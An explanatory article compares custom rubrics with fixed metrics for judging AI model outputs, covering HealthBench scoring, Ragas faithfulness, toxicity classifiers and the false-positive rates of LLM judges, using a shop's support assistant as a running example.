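Pass/fail items don't need a pass mark, but the author has to divide the standard into parts. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) includes a prompt with rules for writing these items. Each item should be a clear yes-or-no question about one thing, specific to the context, and no two should measure the same thing. "The reply is polite and offers an agent" covers two things, so if it fails, the shop can't tell which half was the problem. Autorubric sends each item to the judge model in a separate request, so that a good impression of one quality doesn't influence the verdict on another.

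The program then combines the verdicts. If it reports the share of items passed, the faulty headphones reply scores 0.75. If every item must pass, the reply fails. The second rule suits a shop that tolerates no breach, but it quickly becomes stricter as the list grows. As Asgari and colleagues point out, if ten independent checks each wrongly fail 5% of good outputs, only about 60% of good outputs pass all ten (0.95¹⁰).

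Fixed metrics contain such rules too. According to Google Cloud's *Details for managed rubric-based metrics*, the service's grounding score is 0 if any sentence is unsupported or contradicted by the source, and 1 if every sentence is supported or needs no support. The reply with the false promise of free postage, which scored 0.8 with the Ragas formula, would score 0 with this one.

The content of the checks can matter much more than their format. Asgari and colleagues gave a judge model the same checks as a yes/no list, as one paragraph and as a set of 1-to-5 scales. With six checks written by a person, the judge passed 96% to 98% of the correct security reports in all three formats and caught every flawed one. With twelve checks written by a model, it also caught every flawed report but passed only 4% to 8% of the correct ones. Nearly all the correct reports that failed did so because of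 checks that required things outside the task, such as advice on how to fix a weakness.

The form of the criteria did matter in another experiment by Asgari and colleagues, which used answers and summaries that people had labelled for faithfulness. When ten general faithfulness checks were written as a list and a text had to pass every one, 41% of the faithful texts passed. When the checks were written as a paragraph, 75% passed. Asgari and colleagues think the judge model was less likely to fail a good text for one borderline inference when it considered the checks together. All the judges in these experiments were Claude models, so other models might respond differently.

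### HealthBench: weighted items for each prompt

OpenAI released HealthBench, its test of how well models answer health questions, in May 2025. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reports that OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The test has 5,000 realistic conversations, each with its own physician-written rubric. The rubrics contain more than 48,000 items in total, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to an independent implementation.

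Each rubric item is worth between −10 and +10 points. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) quote one item that gives 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another that deducts 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. They used 3,474 of the rubrics to grade the AI answers at the top of Google's search results. The median rubric had 12 items, and about 30% of all items described something to avoid.

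For each item, a judge model receives the conversation, the response and that item alone, and decides whether the response meets it. The program adds the points of all items met and divides by the highest possible total:

score = points of all items met / sum of the positive points

In an example from *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), a clinician asks about a patient with haemophilia who is bleeding into a joint. The patient's blood pressure keeps falling despite treatment with a clotting factor. The response recommends fluids and more clotting factor but doesn't tell the clinician to call for help.

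| Item | Points | Met? | Points counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says in the first one or two sentences to call for help | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends clotting factor with a specific dose | +8 | No | 0 |

The total is −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12. If the response had begun by telling the clinician to call for help, it would have scored 17/25, or 0.68. If it had said so only at the end, it would have scored 7/25, or 0.28. The first two items partly overlap, which breaks the rule that no two items should measure the same thing. But because of the overlap, a missing emergency call lowers the score much more than a missing dose does.

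Rubric items that describe a fault are awkward to read, because "met" then means the response has the fault. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* includes a prompt for rewriting these items so that meeting one is always good.

Implementations treat negative scores differently. Ravichandran and colleagues raise each negative score to 0 before averaging, while Inspect Evals keeps negative scores and limits only the final average to between 0 and 1. For two responses that score −0.12 and 0.60, the average is 0.30 by the first method and 0.24 by the second.

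Besides the items that physicians wrote for a single conversation, HealthBench has 34 consensus items, which apply to any conversation where they are relevant. Consensus items made up 6,152 of the 41,180 items in the rubrics that Agnoli and colleagues used. They are closer to a fixed metric than the single-conversation items are, because they have the same wording wherever they appear.

Weighted items can penalize omissions, which a faithfulness score does not measure. About 39% of HealthBench's items concern completeness. Google's AI answers earned 54% of the available points for accuracy but only 22% for completeness. Agnoli and colleagues also used an entailment checker to measure the share of statements in these answers that the cited pages supported. That share had almost no rank correlation (0.01) with the answers' combined score for accuracy and completeness under the physicians' standards.

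The shop could write such items for a set of test questions, but not for questions customers have not yet asked. Live replies would need either general criteria or a model that writes the items. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), a later medical benchmark, a model writes weighted items from physicians' answers to real cases.

### Adaptive rubrics

Google Cloud's adaptive rubrics are pass/fail tests that a model writes for each prompt, and they need no expert answer. As with a fixed metric, Google writes the instructions for generating the tests. Every user of the same version gets the same instructions, but the tests differ from prompt to prompt. The judge model gives a reason for its verdict on each test. By default, the tests can cover qualities such as tone, format and whether the response follows instructions, and the user can add guidelines in plain language. In one Google Cloud example, the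 guideline requires a professional tone and forbids financial advice, and the model writes tests for this guideline in addition to its usual ones.

The shop's guideline might be "If the reply refuses a refund, it must offer to connect the customer with a human agent." For the headphones question, the model might turn this into one test and add three more, for whether the reply answers the question, is polite and is clear. The faulty reply would fail only the human-agent test and score 75%. If the model added seven tests instead of three and the reply passed them all, it would score 87.5%. To enforce the rule, the shop would have to look at the result of that one test or check the rule with a separate pass/fail criterion.

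Users can also have the tests written in advance and, as Google Cloud suggests, review and customize them before using the same list to grade several models. After this review, the list works much like a HealthBench rubric without the weights.

Model-written checks need this review because they can require things the user never wanted. Review by a model may not help. In experiments by Asgari and colleagues, one set of model-written checks passed only 5.6% of the correct security reports, and three rounds of review by a model left that figure unchanged. The researchers then showed the model 36 reports along with the correct verdicts and let it revise the checks once. The revised checks passed more than 80% of the correct reports and still caught every flaw the old ones had caught.

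## Which agrees better with human raters?

Custom criteria agree better with human raters on some tasks, and fixed metrics do on others. Ragas faithfulness scores agreed with human raters much better than a judge model given only a definition of faithfulness and a scale, but worse than a judge prompt written for one particular type of question. On toxicity, judge models with a written rating scale came closer to human ratings than the Perspective and Detoxify classifiers did, though the comparison was somewhat unfair to the classifiers.

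Direct comparisons like these are rare. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites the survey by Yang and colleagues, in which fewer than 8% of the papers that used a judge model had checked it against human judgment. Most of the other studies test one method at a time, with different outputs and different raters, so higher agreement in one study than in another doesn't show that its method is better.

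### Claim checking against a bare definition

Es and colleagues tested Ragas in 2023 on WikiEval, a small dataset they built from 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022. They had ChatGPT write a question about each page's introduction and answer it from that text. Then they made worse versions of these examples. They got unfaithful answers by having ChatGPT answer without seeing the page, and less relevant ones by asking it to answer incompletely. Context relevance scores the retrieved text rather than the answer, so for that metric they added loosely related sentences to the introduction. Two people compared the versions and agreed with each other in about 95% of cases on faithfulness and context relevance and about 90% on answer relevance. They settled the rest by discussion.

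ChatGPT also judged the versions in three ways: by following the Ragas procedures, by scoring each version from 0 to 10 after reading a short definition of the quality, and by reading a definition and picking the better version directly. The table shows how often each method preferred the same version as the human raters. Guessing would give about 0.50.

| Method | Faithfulness | Answer relevance | Context relevance |
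|---|---|---|---|
| Ragas | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Definition and 0–10 scale | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Definition and direct choice | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

The 0–10 scale came with a two-sentence definition of faithfulness as consistency with the context, with a penalty for any claim that can't be deduced from it. Ragas applies the same standard but adds a procedure of listing the claims, checking each one, and counting those that are supported. A judge that only has to produce a number can skip these steps.

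Counting also gives finer scores. Es and colleagues broke ties on the 0–10 scale at random, which can lower accuracy a lot. If the judge gave equal scores to 56% of the pairs and ordered all the others correctly, it would be right on 44% plus half of 56%, or 72%. Es and colleagues don't report how many ties there were, so the 0.72 could reflect poor judgment, a coarse scale or both.

The faithfulness test was also easy. Ragas only had to tell answers ChatGPT wrote with the page from answers it wrote without it. The events took place after ChatGPT's training data ended, so the answers written without the page could hardly match it. A support assistant's faults are usually harder to spot, such as a single false promise in an otherwise accurate reply. On answer relevance, where Es and colleagues describe the differences as often very subtle, Ragas agreed with human raters 78% of the time.

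This experiment compares two ways of applying one definition, so it doesn't show that ready-made definitions are better than custom ones. A developer can put the same steps into a custom prompt. Hussain and Nielbo did this in *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) for the Danish national encyclopedia's question-answering system. Their prompt has the judge model extract an answer's main claims, check each one against the sources, and then choose one of five described levels, from "major hallucinations" to full support.

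### Ragas against experts

Later checks of Ragas used newer judge models and answers with more ordinary faults. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, ran the faithfulness metric with GPT-5.1 on 50 answers to questions from three public datasets. Two experts scored the same answers from 0 (the context supports none of the claims) to 1 (it supports all of them), without seeing each other's scores or Ragas's.

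| | Expert 1 and expert 2 | Ragas and expert 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Rank correlation (Kendall) | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Scores within 0.1 of each other | 80% | 54% |
| Scores within 0.2 of each other | 96% | 86% |
| Mean error | 0.07 | 0.11 |

With expert 2, Ragas had a correlation of 0.77. It followed the experts fairly closely, but less closely than they followed each other.

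The pass mark determines whether that is good enough. With a pass mark of 0.5, kappa between Ragas and expert 1 is 0.92, close to the 0.93 between the experts. But a shop that tolerates no invented promises needs a pass mark of 1.0. One false promise in a reply with five claims lowers the score by 0.2, and Ragas differed from expert 1 by more than 0.2 on 14% of the answers.

The experts' instructions contained Ragas' own definition of faithfulness. The study therefore tests how well the metric applies that definition, and people with their own idea of a good answer might agree with it much less. Martin and colleagues found only a weak relation between how well the source supported an answer and ratings of the answer's overall quality.

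Agreement on single answers also doesn't guarantee a correct ranking of systems. Levy and colleagues used Ragas to compare 122 versions of a RAG system, and they warn that 50 human-rated answers, fewer than one per version, are too few to validate that ranking. In a separate test, two language models compared pairs of answers from 12 versions, and the resulting ranking had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the Ragas ranking. With only 12 versions, this could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the Ragas ranking.

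Answer length is one possible reason for such mismatches. Levy and colleagues generated short, neutral and detailed answers to the same 50 questions. The short answers averaged 40 tokens and scored 0.82 for faithfulness, while the detailed ones averaged 249 tokens and scored 0.64. After a statistical adjustment for length, the short answers scored 0.71 and the detailed ones 0.82. One version of an assistant may therefore score lower on faithfulness than another only because it writes longer answers.

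### High agreement that misses the faults

When nearly all answers are good, a metric can agree with people on almost every answer and still miss every bad one. In *ragR*, Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt four Ragas metrics for the R programming language and tested them with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, as the judge. They asked a RAG system 30 questions about each of three texts: an anatomy textbook, a policy brief on social media in education, and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Two annotators then checked the statements that the judge had extracted from the answers.

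| Source text | Statements | Agreement, judge and people | Kappa, judge and people | Kappa between the people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy textbook | 131 | 90% | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Policy brief | 175 | 93% | −0.01 | 0.62 |
| *Alice* | 77 | 90% | 0.30 | 0.75 |

Suppose a person flags 11 of the 175 statements about the policy brief, and the judge flags only one, which isn't among the 11. They agree on the other 163 (93%), and kappa is −0.01. These figures match those in the table, even though the judge misses every statement the person flagged.

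Rehman and colleagues consider low kappas normal when one label is this rare. They report that Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that stays close to raw agreement in such cases, was about 0.9 for all three texts. But the annotators faced the same imbalance, and their kappas with each other were between 0.60 and 0.75, so the rarity of faults can't explain the whole gap. Rehman and colleagues also note that the judge and the annotators seldom picked the same unsupported statements.

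The judge did better on context precision, which depends on whether each retrieved passage was useful. Both labels were common, and the judge's kappa with the annotators was between 0.59 and 0.72, compared with 0.89 to 0.93 between the annotators. On answer relevance, the annotators gave full marks to all 60 answers about the textbook and the policy brief. The Ragas-style score, converted to the annotators' three-point scale, was lower for 10% of the textbook answers and 20% of the policy brief answers.

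Custom prompts have the same problem when faults are rare. In Hussain and Nielbo's study, three people rated 100 of the encyclopedia system's answers from 1 to 5, and the model Qwen3-32B rated the same answers using the custom prompt.

| | Faithfulness | Answer relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Average human rating | 4.78 | 4.18 |
| Average rating by the judge model | 4.82 | 4.24 |
| Judge model's mean error | 0.18 | 0.17 |
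| Mean error if every answer got a 5 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| Rank correlation, judge and people | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Krippendorff's alpha among the people | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The judge model's errors were almost the same size for relevance and faithfulness, but only its relevance scores show much skill. On faithfulness, a program that gave every answer a 5 would have done nearly as well. Agreement among the human raters on faithfulness, measured by alpha, was close to zero, which Hussain and Nielbo attribute to the narrow range of ratings rather than real disagreement. In either case, the ratings contain little information about which answers were less faithful, so they can't strictly test any metric.

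People can agree well on RAG answers when the task is more clearly defined. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), three experts compared each of 1,994 answers with a reference answer and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. Their kappa was 0.79. Unlike a question about general quality, a reference answer gives all the experts the same things to look for.

Agreement with human raters also depends on the judge model. For *Averaging Bias* (2026), language models checked 492 sentences from 100 summaries one at a time, and a person labelled the same sentences. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the person on 10% to 14% of the sentences, depending on the dataset, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on up to 29%. The published agreement for a ready-made faithfulness metric may therefore not apply when a developer runs it with a cheaper judge model than the one tested.

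### A definition that doesn't fit the task

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) ran Ragas and a custom prompt on the same answers in a small pilot, which none of these other studies did. It used questions that the source material answers only in part. For example, an applicant asks whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English test score is needed, and whether a 70% average is enough. If the material covers only the first two, a good reply answers those and states that the material doesn't cover the third.

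The custom prompt had the judge give a separate verdict on each part of the question and accept "I don't know" where the material didn't contain the answer. Mohammadi labelled 20 replies by hand and found at least one unsupported claim in 15 of them. The custom judge matched these labels on 19 replies. Ragas faithfulness matched them on 15, when any score below 1 was counted as flagging an unsupported claim. Both ran on the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so the difference came from the instructions and the scoring.

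Ragas was right about 15 of the 20 replies only because it scored all 20 below 1 and so flagged every one. A lower cut-off would not have helped, since no cut-off separated the 5 clean replies from the rest. Ragas had counted advice, arithmetic on figures in the material, and sentences like "I don't have that information" as unsupported, because the material didn't state them.

Mohammadi doesn't regard this as a flaw in Ragas, which measures whether a reply stays within its source. The metric doesn't suit a task in which the right response is sometimes to decline to answer. Rehman and colleagues left out unanswerable questions for the same reason, so their 90% agreement doesn't apply to this case. The shop would face this case whenever its policy doesn't cover a customer's question.

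The pilot also gave the custom judge an advantage. Mohammadi wrote the rubric and was the only labeller, so the prompt and the labels reflect one person's idea of a fault. That may be fine for a shop that wants its own rules enforced, but another labeller might have agreed with the judge less often.

Judging whether a whole reply contains any unsupported claim is also easier than judging each part. Mohammadi checked the part-by-part verdicts in three rounds, each with 30 parts from new replies.

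| Round | Rubric | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No verdict for a correct answer with an unsupported addition | 28 of 30 | 0.89 |
| 2 | That verdict added | 18 of 30 | 0.45 |
| 3 | Rules added for borderline cases | 20 of 30 | 0.52 |

Agreement fell by a third when the rubric required a finer distinction. Mohammadi attributes only three of the 12 disagreements in round 2 to additions that the judge missed, attributes five to labelling errors, and considers four borderline. In round 3, many of the hard cases were answers that made slightly stronger claims than the source. For instance, the source might report that many job sites prohibit bots, and the answer would turn this into a flat "no". A stronger judge model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, agreed with the round 3 labels on 22 parts, with a kappa of 0.61.

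### Toxicity: a written scale against trained classifiers

Vaugrante and Hagendorff had the model Grok 4.1 write sentences ranging from harmless remarks to stereotypes and insults. They left out the most toxic ones to protect the raters. Fifteen people rated each of 521 sentences from 1 (not at all toxic) to 7 (very toxic). Ten language models then rated the same sentences with three prompts and four numerical scales, which makes 120 judge designs. The researchers converted all the scores, including the probabilities from Perspective and Detoxify, to the 1–7 scale.

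| | Average bias | Mean error per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Judge models (average of 120 designs) | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| Perspective | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Detoxify | 1.03 | 1.31 |

Bias here is the average difference from the human ratings, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. The table shows its absolute value. Both classifiers rated the sentences lower than people did, on average. Even the most biased of the 120 judge designs had a bias of 0.76, slightly smaller than Perspective's. Some prompts included example sentences with ratings, which could have given the judges an unfair advantage, but the average bias was only 0.21 with the prompt that had no examples.

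The conversion is a more serious problem. The researchers rescaled the classifiers' probabilities from 0–1 to 1–7 as if they measured severity, which is what the raters judged. Suppose people rate three sentences 2, 4 and 6, and a classifier gives them probabilities of 0.05, 0.30 and 0.70. These become 1.3, 2.8 and 5.2, with a mean error of 0.9 points. Yet the classifier ranks the sentences correctly, and a moderator could get the desired decisions by choosing a suitable cut-off.

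The results fit this explanation. Perspective's bias of 0.82 is nearly as large as its mean error of 0.97, so almost all of the error is in one direction. Ratings that were too low account for about 0.90 points of the mean error, and ratings that were too high account for less than 0.10. Adding a constant to every score would remove the bias.

The paper doesn't give a rank correlation between the classifiers' scores and the human ratings, which would show whether the classifiers order the sentences correctly. The "rank-biserial correlation" it reports, 0.74 for Perspective and 0.63 for Detoxify, instead measures how consistently a method's scores fall on one side of the human ratings, so a high value means a systematic error.

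The conversion may not be the whole explanation. One sample sentence in the prompts, rated 4, describes Southerners as too slow and polite to get things done efficiently. It contains no rude words, and classifiers trained on online comments can miss such remarks, as an early version of Perspective did with Holocaust denial. If the classifiers miss polite stereotypes but catch insults, adding a constant won't fix their scores. The experiment shows that, without any adjustment, judge models reproduce human severity ratings better than the classifiers do, but it doesn't establish whether they are also better at telling toxic sentences from harmless ones.

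The evidence is stronger for sentiment, meaning how positive or negative a text is. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten people rate the sentiment of each of 501 other sentences and compared the judge models with VADER and TextBlob, two programs that rely on word lists and rules. The programs had average biases of 0.05 and 0.02 points, lower than the judge models' 0.07, but their mean errors were 1.18 and 1.46 points, against 0.37 for the judge models. The programs' errors went in both directions and cancelled out in the average bias, so adding a constant to their scores wouldn't help.

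The judge models in the toxicity test were much larger than the classifiers. They were also given a written definition of toxicity at run time, whereas the classifiers had learned theirs from labelled comments. Guard models such as Llama Guard, which also use a written policy, could help separate the effect of size from that of the written definition, but the experiment didn't include any. The results therefore don't show whether a guard model given the shop's conduct policy would be as good as a general judge model.

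### Scale, prompt and model

The 120 designs also show which choices affect a judge's agreement with people. The numerical scale made the largest difference on toxicity. The average bias was between 0.10 and 0.13 on the 1 to 7, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 scales, but 0.31 on the −3 to 3 scale, because judges rated the sentences as too toxic. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect that the models read the zero on this scale as "neutral". If a judge gives a harmless sentence a 0 for this reason, that score converts to 4 out of 7, which means moderately toxic in the human raters' instructions. For one combination of model and prompt, changing the scale shifted the bias by 0.93 points.

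Longer prompts improved the toxicity ratings.

| Prompt | Average bias | Mean error | Alpha with the human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One instruction and the scale | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.910 |
| More guidance and three examples | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.916 |
| Every score described, with principles, steps and more examples | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.941 |

On sentiment, by contrast, alpha was between 0.963 and 0.964 for all three prompts. The human raters also agreed more closely with each other on sentiment (an alpha of 0.86) than on toxicity (0.68). Extra detail seems to help most when a word means different things to different people. But in a separate test by the same researchers, where judges marked answers as correct or incorrect, longer prompts made the judges stricter but not more accurate.

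The judges' alphas are higher than the human raters' 0.68, but this doesn't mean that the models rate toxicity better than people do. The human alpha measures how well individual raters agree with each other, while the judges' alphas measure how well each design agrees with the combined ratings of 15 people. Combining ratings removes much of the difference between individuals, so a careful human rater would probably also agree better with the group than with any one member.

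Six different models came first on toxicity across the 12 combinations of prompt and scale. GLM-5.3 came first in four combinations but ninth in two. Changing only the model shifted the bias by up to 0.53 points. Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend combining judges based on different models. Groups of three had about 35% less bias on toxicity than single judges, and larger groups brought little further improvement.

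### Why the same metric can win and lose

Ragas faithfulness agreed with human raters clearly better than a two-sentence definition did on WikiEval, but worse than a custom rubric did in Mohammadi's pilot. These results are compatible because a judge prompt both defines the fault and sets out how to look for it. On WikiEval, the raters and both judges applied the same notion of faithfulness, so the method with the better search procedure agreed more closely with the raters. In Mohammadi's pilot, Ragas had a sound procedure but the wrong definition for the task. Checking every sentence then lowers agreement, because a thorough judge will find every "I don't know" and mark it as unsupported.

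Specific criteria can likewise help or harm. In experiments with security reports, Asgari and colleagues used six checks written by a person and twelve written by a model. Both lists were much more detailed than a general request for a verdict, but only the person's list kept to what the task required.

In the toxicity experiment, the longer prompts included examples with ratings from the same survey that supplied the human scores. These rated examples gave the judge models direct information about the raters' standards, which may partly explain why the longer prompts worked better.

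Criteria written for a single prompt, such as HealthBench's, can include even more of what the raters know. A general check can't specify the advice a patient with particular symptoms needs. This is consistent with the near-zero correlation Agnoli and colleagues found between source support and the physicians' standards.

A more powerful judge model can't make up for a rule the shop leaves out. A manager will fail the headphones reply, but a judge asked only whether the reply is helpful will probably pass it. The shop may need only a one-line criterion for friendliness, because the judge model and the manager probably already have much the same idea of what friendly means.

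## How many false positives does each produce, and why?

Neither custom criteria nor fixed metrics have a typical false-positive rate. In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a fixed metric, Ragas faithfulness, on answers to financial questions, and 25% to 32% of the metric's flags were wrong. In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) describe 21 custom judges at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. More than 99% of those judges' flags were wrong at first, and 51% were wrong after a revision. These figures can't show which kind produces more false positives, because faults were common in the first test and very rare in the second.

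### Rare faults and repeated checks

Suppose the shop's assistant sends 10,000 replies and 200 of them (2%) are faulty. A check correctly flags 90% of the faulty replies, or 180. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 good replies, producing 490 false positives. Only 27% of the 670 flags are correct.

The check's precision is the share of its flags that are right, and its recall is the share of faulty replies it catches. Precision depends heavily on how common faults are, while recall here is 90% regardless.

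| Faulty replies in 10,000 | Correct flags | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
| 200 | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 20 | 18 | 499 | 3% |

Even if the check caught all 200 faulty replies, its precision would be only 29%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% instead would raise precision to 65%. The check also flags 6.7% of replies when only 2% are faulty, so the shop would have to correct the 6.7% figure before reporting it.

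Running several checks increases false positives. If five independent checks each wrongly flag 5% of good replies, about 23% of good replies (1 − 0.95⁵) will get at least one flag. This applies equally to ready-made metrics and custom criteria.

Real checks are rarely independent. If five checks each wrongly flag 5% of good replies, the share flagged by at least one can range from 5%, when they all flag the same replies, to 25%, when they never flag the same one. Checks that share a judge model probably share some of its mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the votes in juries of Qwen3 models, and 0.66 to 0.71 in juries of MiniMax models. The models in each jury all answered the same question, so checks for different faults may overlap less.

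MagicSchool had both rare faults and many checks. Its 21 judges each graded 2,482 test cases and together raised 4,002 flags, of which the team confirmed 24. On average, a judge flagged about 8% of cases, which would be tolerable if faults were common. In six months of regular use, the judges gave 2.5 million verdicts, including 140,000 fails. A second model did not confirm 94% of those fails. The second model could be wrong too, but the staff who reviewed the flags clearly spent much of their time on good outputs.

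### Why faithfulness metrics flag good answers

A faithfulness metric can flag a true statement because the source doesn't contain it. If the shop's assistant adds that headphones should be well wrapped before posting, Ragas will probably count the advice as unsupported. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) defend this strictness for business documents. Whether a subscription includes priority support can vary by plan and change over time, so a model's memory of it is unreliable. A shop might want to flag claims about its policy that the model makes from memory, but not common knowledge about packaging. The standard definition of faithfulness doesn't distinguish between the two.

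Correct inferences also cause false positives. In an example by Yu and colleagues, separate sentences in a policy state that:

- only the free-trial plan qualifies for an extension;
- only new users who verify their identity are eligible;
- eligible users may request one extension of seven days.

An answer contains the correct claim that verified new users can get one seven-day extension of the free trial. A checker that processes two neighbouring sentences at a time finds no support for this claim because no pair contains all the evidence.

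In the paper's experiments, precision was 0.64 to 0.68 when the checker read 15 sentences at a time, and 0.77 to 0.78 when it read 25 or 35. Adding a second check against the whole source caught more faults on two datasets but didn't reduce false positives further. Precision barely changed on one dataset and fell from 0.81 to 0.78 on the other. Scattered evidence therefore explains only some of the false positives.

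Polite filler can cause false positives when the judge model treats it as a claim. For example, a returns policy can't support "We're sure you'll love the replacement." In Mohammadi's pilot, Ragas treated even "I don't have that information" as a claim. Google Cloud's grounding metric avoids some of these errors by exempting sentences that need no support.

DeepEval's faithfulness metric penalises only claims that contradict the source, so it passes common knowledge and filler, but also invented claims that the source doesn't address. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used this metric to compare several ways of retrieving documents. The systems scored between 0.893 and 0.902 with retrieved text and 0.978 without it, because an answer can't contradict an empty source. The shop's false promise of free postage would also pass, because the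 policy doesn't mention postage.

### Why toxicity classifiers flag harmless text

A toxicity classifier learns which words and phrases are common in comments that people labelled toxic. If the word "gay" appears mostly in insults in the training data, the classifier may treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity and give "I'm a gay man" a high score. Dialect can also cause false positives, because annotators who don't know that a phrase is friendly among the people who use it may label it rude, and the classifier then learns their mistake.

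The classifier may wrongly flag quoted abuse because it can detect the offensive words without detecting that the writer is reporting them. Suppose a customer complains about a delivery driver and the assistant replies, "I'm sorry that our driver called you an idiot." The reply is considerate, but it contains an insult. A judge model could avoid this error if its written criterion allowed quoting abuse in order to apologise for it.

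A classifier can flag too much of one kind of text and too little of another. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, Perspective and Detoxify generally rated sentences as less toxic than people did. Raising the cut-off to avoid flagging harmless mentions of identity could therefore make them miss more stereotypes that are worded politely.

### Why custom judges flag good answers

Vague words in a custom criterion force the judge model to choose an interpretation. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses a rubric that OpenAI proposed for detecting political bias in ChatGPT. The rubric relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "valid justification", which different political traditions understand differently. If the shop's criterion is "The reply must be helpful", the judge model might fail a correct reply about opened headphones because it doesn't recommend another pair.

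The false-positive rate can vary widely between criteria, even when the same model applies them. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) used a language model to assess software requirements, the written statements of what a program must do. The model raised the most false alarms about "conformance", at a rate that varied a lot between runs, and none about "correctness" or "appropriateness". "Appropriateness" is a vague term, so vagueness alone can't explain the difference. A judge that seldom flags anything can also easily have a false-positive rate of zero.

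Long checklists cause false positives because each item gives the judge model another reason to fail an answer. Rohlfs and colleagues identified this as a common cause at MagicSchool and rewrote many of the rubrics. They used three kinds of edit:

- fail only clear violations, and pass anything that is a judgment call;
- fail only if the fault dominates the response;
- judge the response as a whole, so that a single checklist item can't fail it.

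The team also chose a judge model for each rubric and ran some judges up to five times, flagging a response only if every run failed it. False positives on the test cases fell by 99%, from 3,978 to 45. Confirmed faults rose from 24 to 43, so the revised judges weren't simply flagging less of everything. The judge for shallow answers changed the most, going from flagging 55% of the cases to 0.12%. Because the team changed rubrics, models and repetitions together, the totals don't show how much each change contributed.

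The team tested the softer judges on 570 flagrant failures, which language models had generated and people had reviewed, and the judges caught all of them. But the team had removed borderline examples, so the test doesn't show how many ordinary faults the judges now miss. The second edit would be dangerous for the shop, because a single false promise doesn't dominate a long, accurate reply, so the judge could pass it.

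*PReMISE* (2026) lists several narrower ways to repair a criterion, including adding a condition for when it applies, wording it in terms of things the judge can observe, and splitting it into smaller criteria. These edits are meant to stop bad answers from passing, but the first two could also prevent false positives. The shop could replace "The reply must be helpful" with "If the reply refuses a refund, it must offer to connect the customer with a person", and add that "I can put you through to a colleague" counts as such an offer.

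The model behind the judge also affects the number of false positives. At MagicSchool, a vendor's upgrade of one judge model lowered the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, and an investigation found that the answers hadn't got worse.

### Different detectors on the same RAG answers

Tan and colleagues compared ready-made metrics with plain judges, which are language models prompted to say whether an answer is faithful. The answers came from two models, the very small Qwen3-0.6b and the stronger GPT-4.1 mini. The ready-made metrics Ragas, TruLens and RefChecker all ran on GPT-4.1, so their results can be compared with those of GPT-4.1 as a plain judge. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

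| Detector | Qwen answers: faults caught (of 128) | Qwen answers: false positives | GPT-4.1 mini answers: faults caught (of 83) | GPT-4.1 mini answers: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, plain judge | 110 | 34 | 33 | 2 |
| Ragas | 115 | 53 | 64 | 21 |
| TruLens | 69 | 8 | 80 | 83 |
| RefChecker | 88 | 16 | 10 | 4 |
| GPT-5, plain judge | 119 | 35 | 55 | 5 |

Ragas raised 19 more false positives than the plain GPT-4.1 judge on both sets of answers, one from a small model and one from a stronger model. It also caught more faults, but only 5 more in the small model's answers, compared with 31 more in the stronger model's. TruLens raised the fewest false positives on one set and by far the most on the other, so a developer who tested it on an old assistant could see far more false positives after upgrading the assistant.

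A trained detector, rather than people, labeled these answers. Tan and colleagues kept an answer only if at least one of two language models agreed with the label, which probably removed some hard cases. They were also testing a detector of their own.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a human-labelled dataset of 3,224 answers from three models, with up to six annotators for each sentence. The paper tests a plain judge based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a small model fine-tuned on labelled examples, and SelfCheckGPT, which has a model answer the same question several times and, in this version, uses an entailment checker to see whether the answers support each other. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

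| Dataset | Plain judge | SelfCheckGPT with Claude | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (faults written on request) | 0.78 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.86 | 1.00 / 0.99 |
| RAGTruth (natural faults) | 0.48 / 0.86 | 0.21 / 0.92 | 0.64 / 0.70 |
| TRIVIA+ (natural faults) | 0.60 / 0.82 | 0.63 / 0.73 | 0.58 / 0.77 |

The fine-tuned model was almost perfect at finding errors that a language model had written on request, but much worse at finding errors that arose naturally. A metric's published accuracy may therefore mean little if its test set contains artificial errors.

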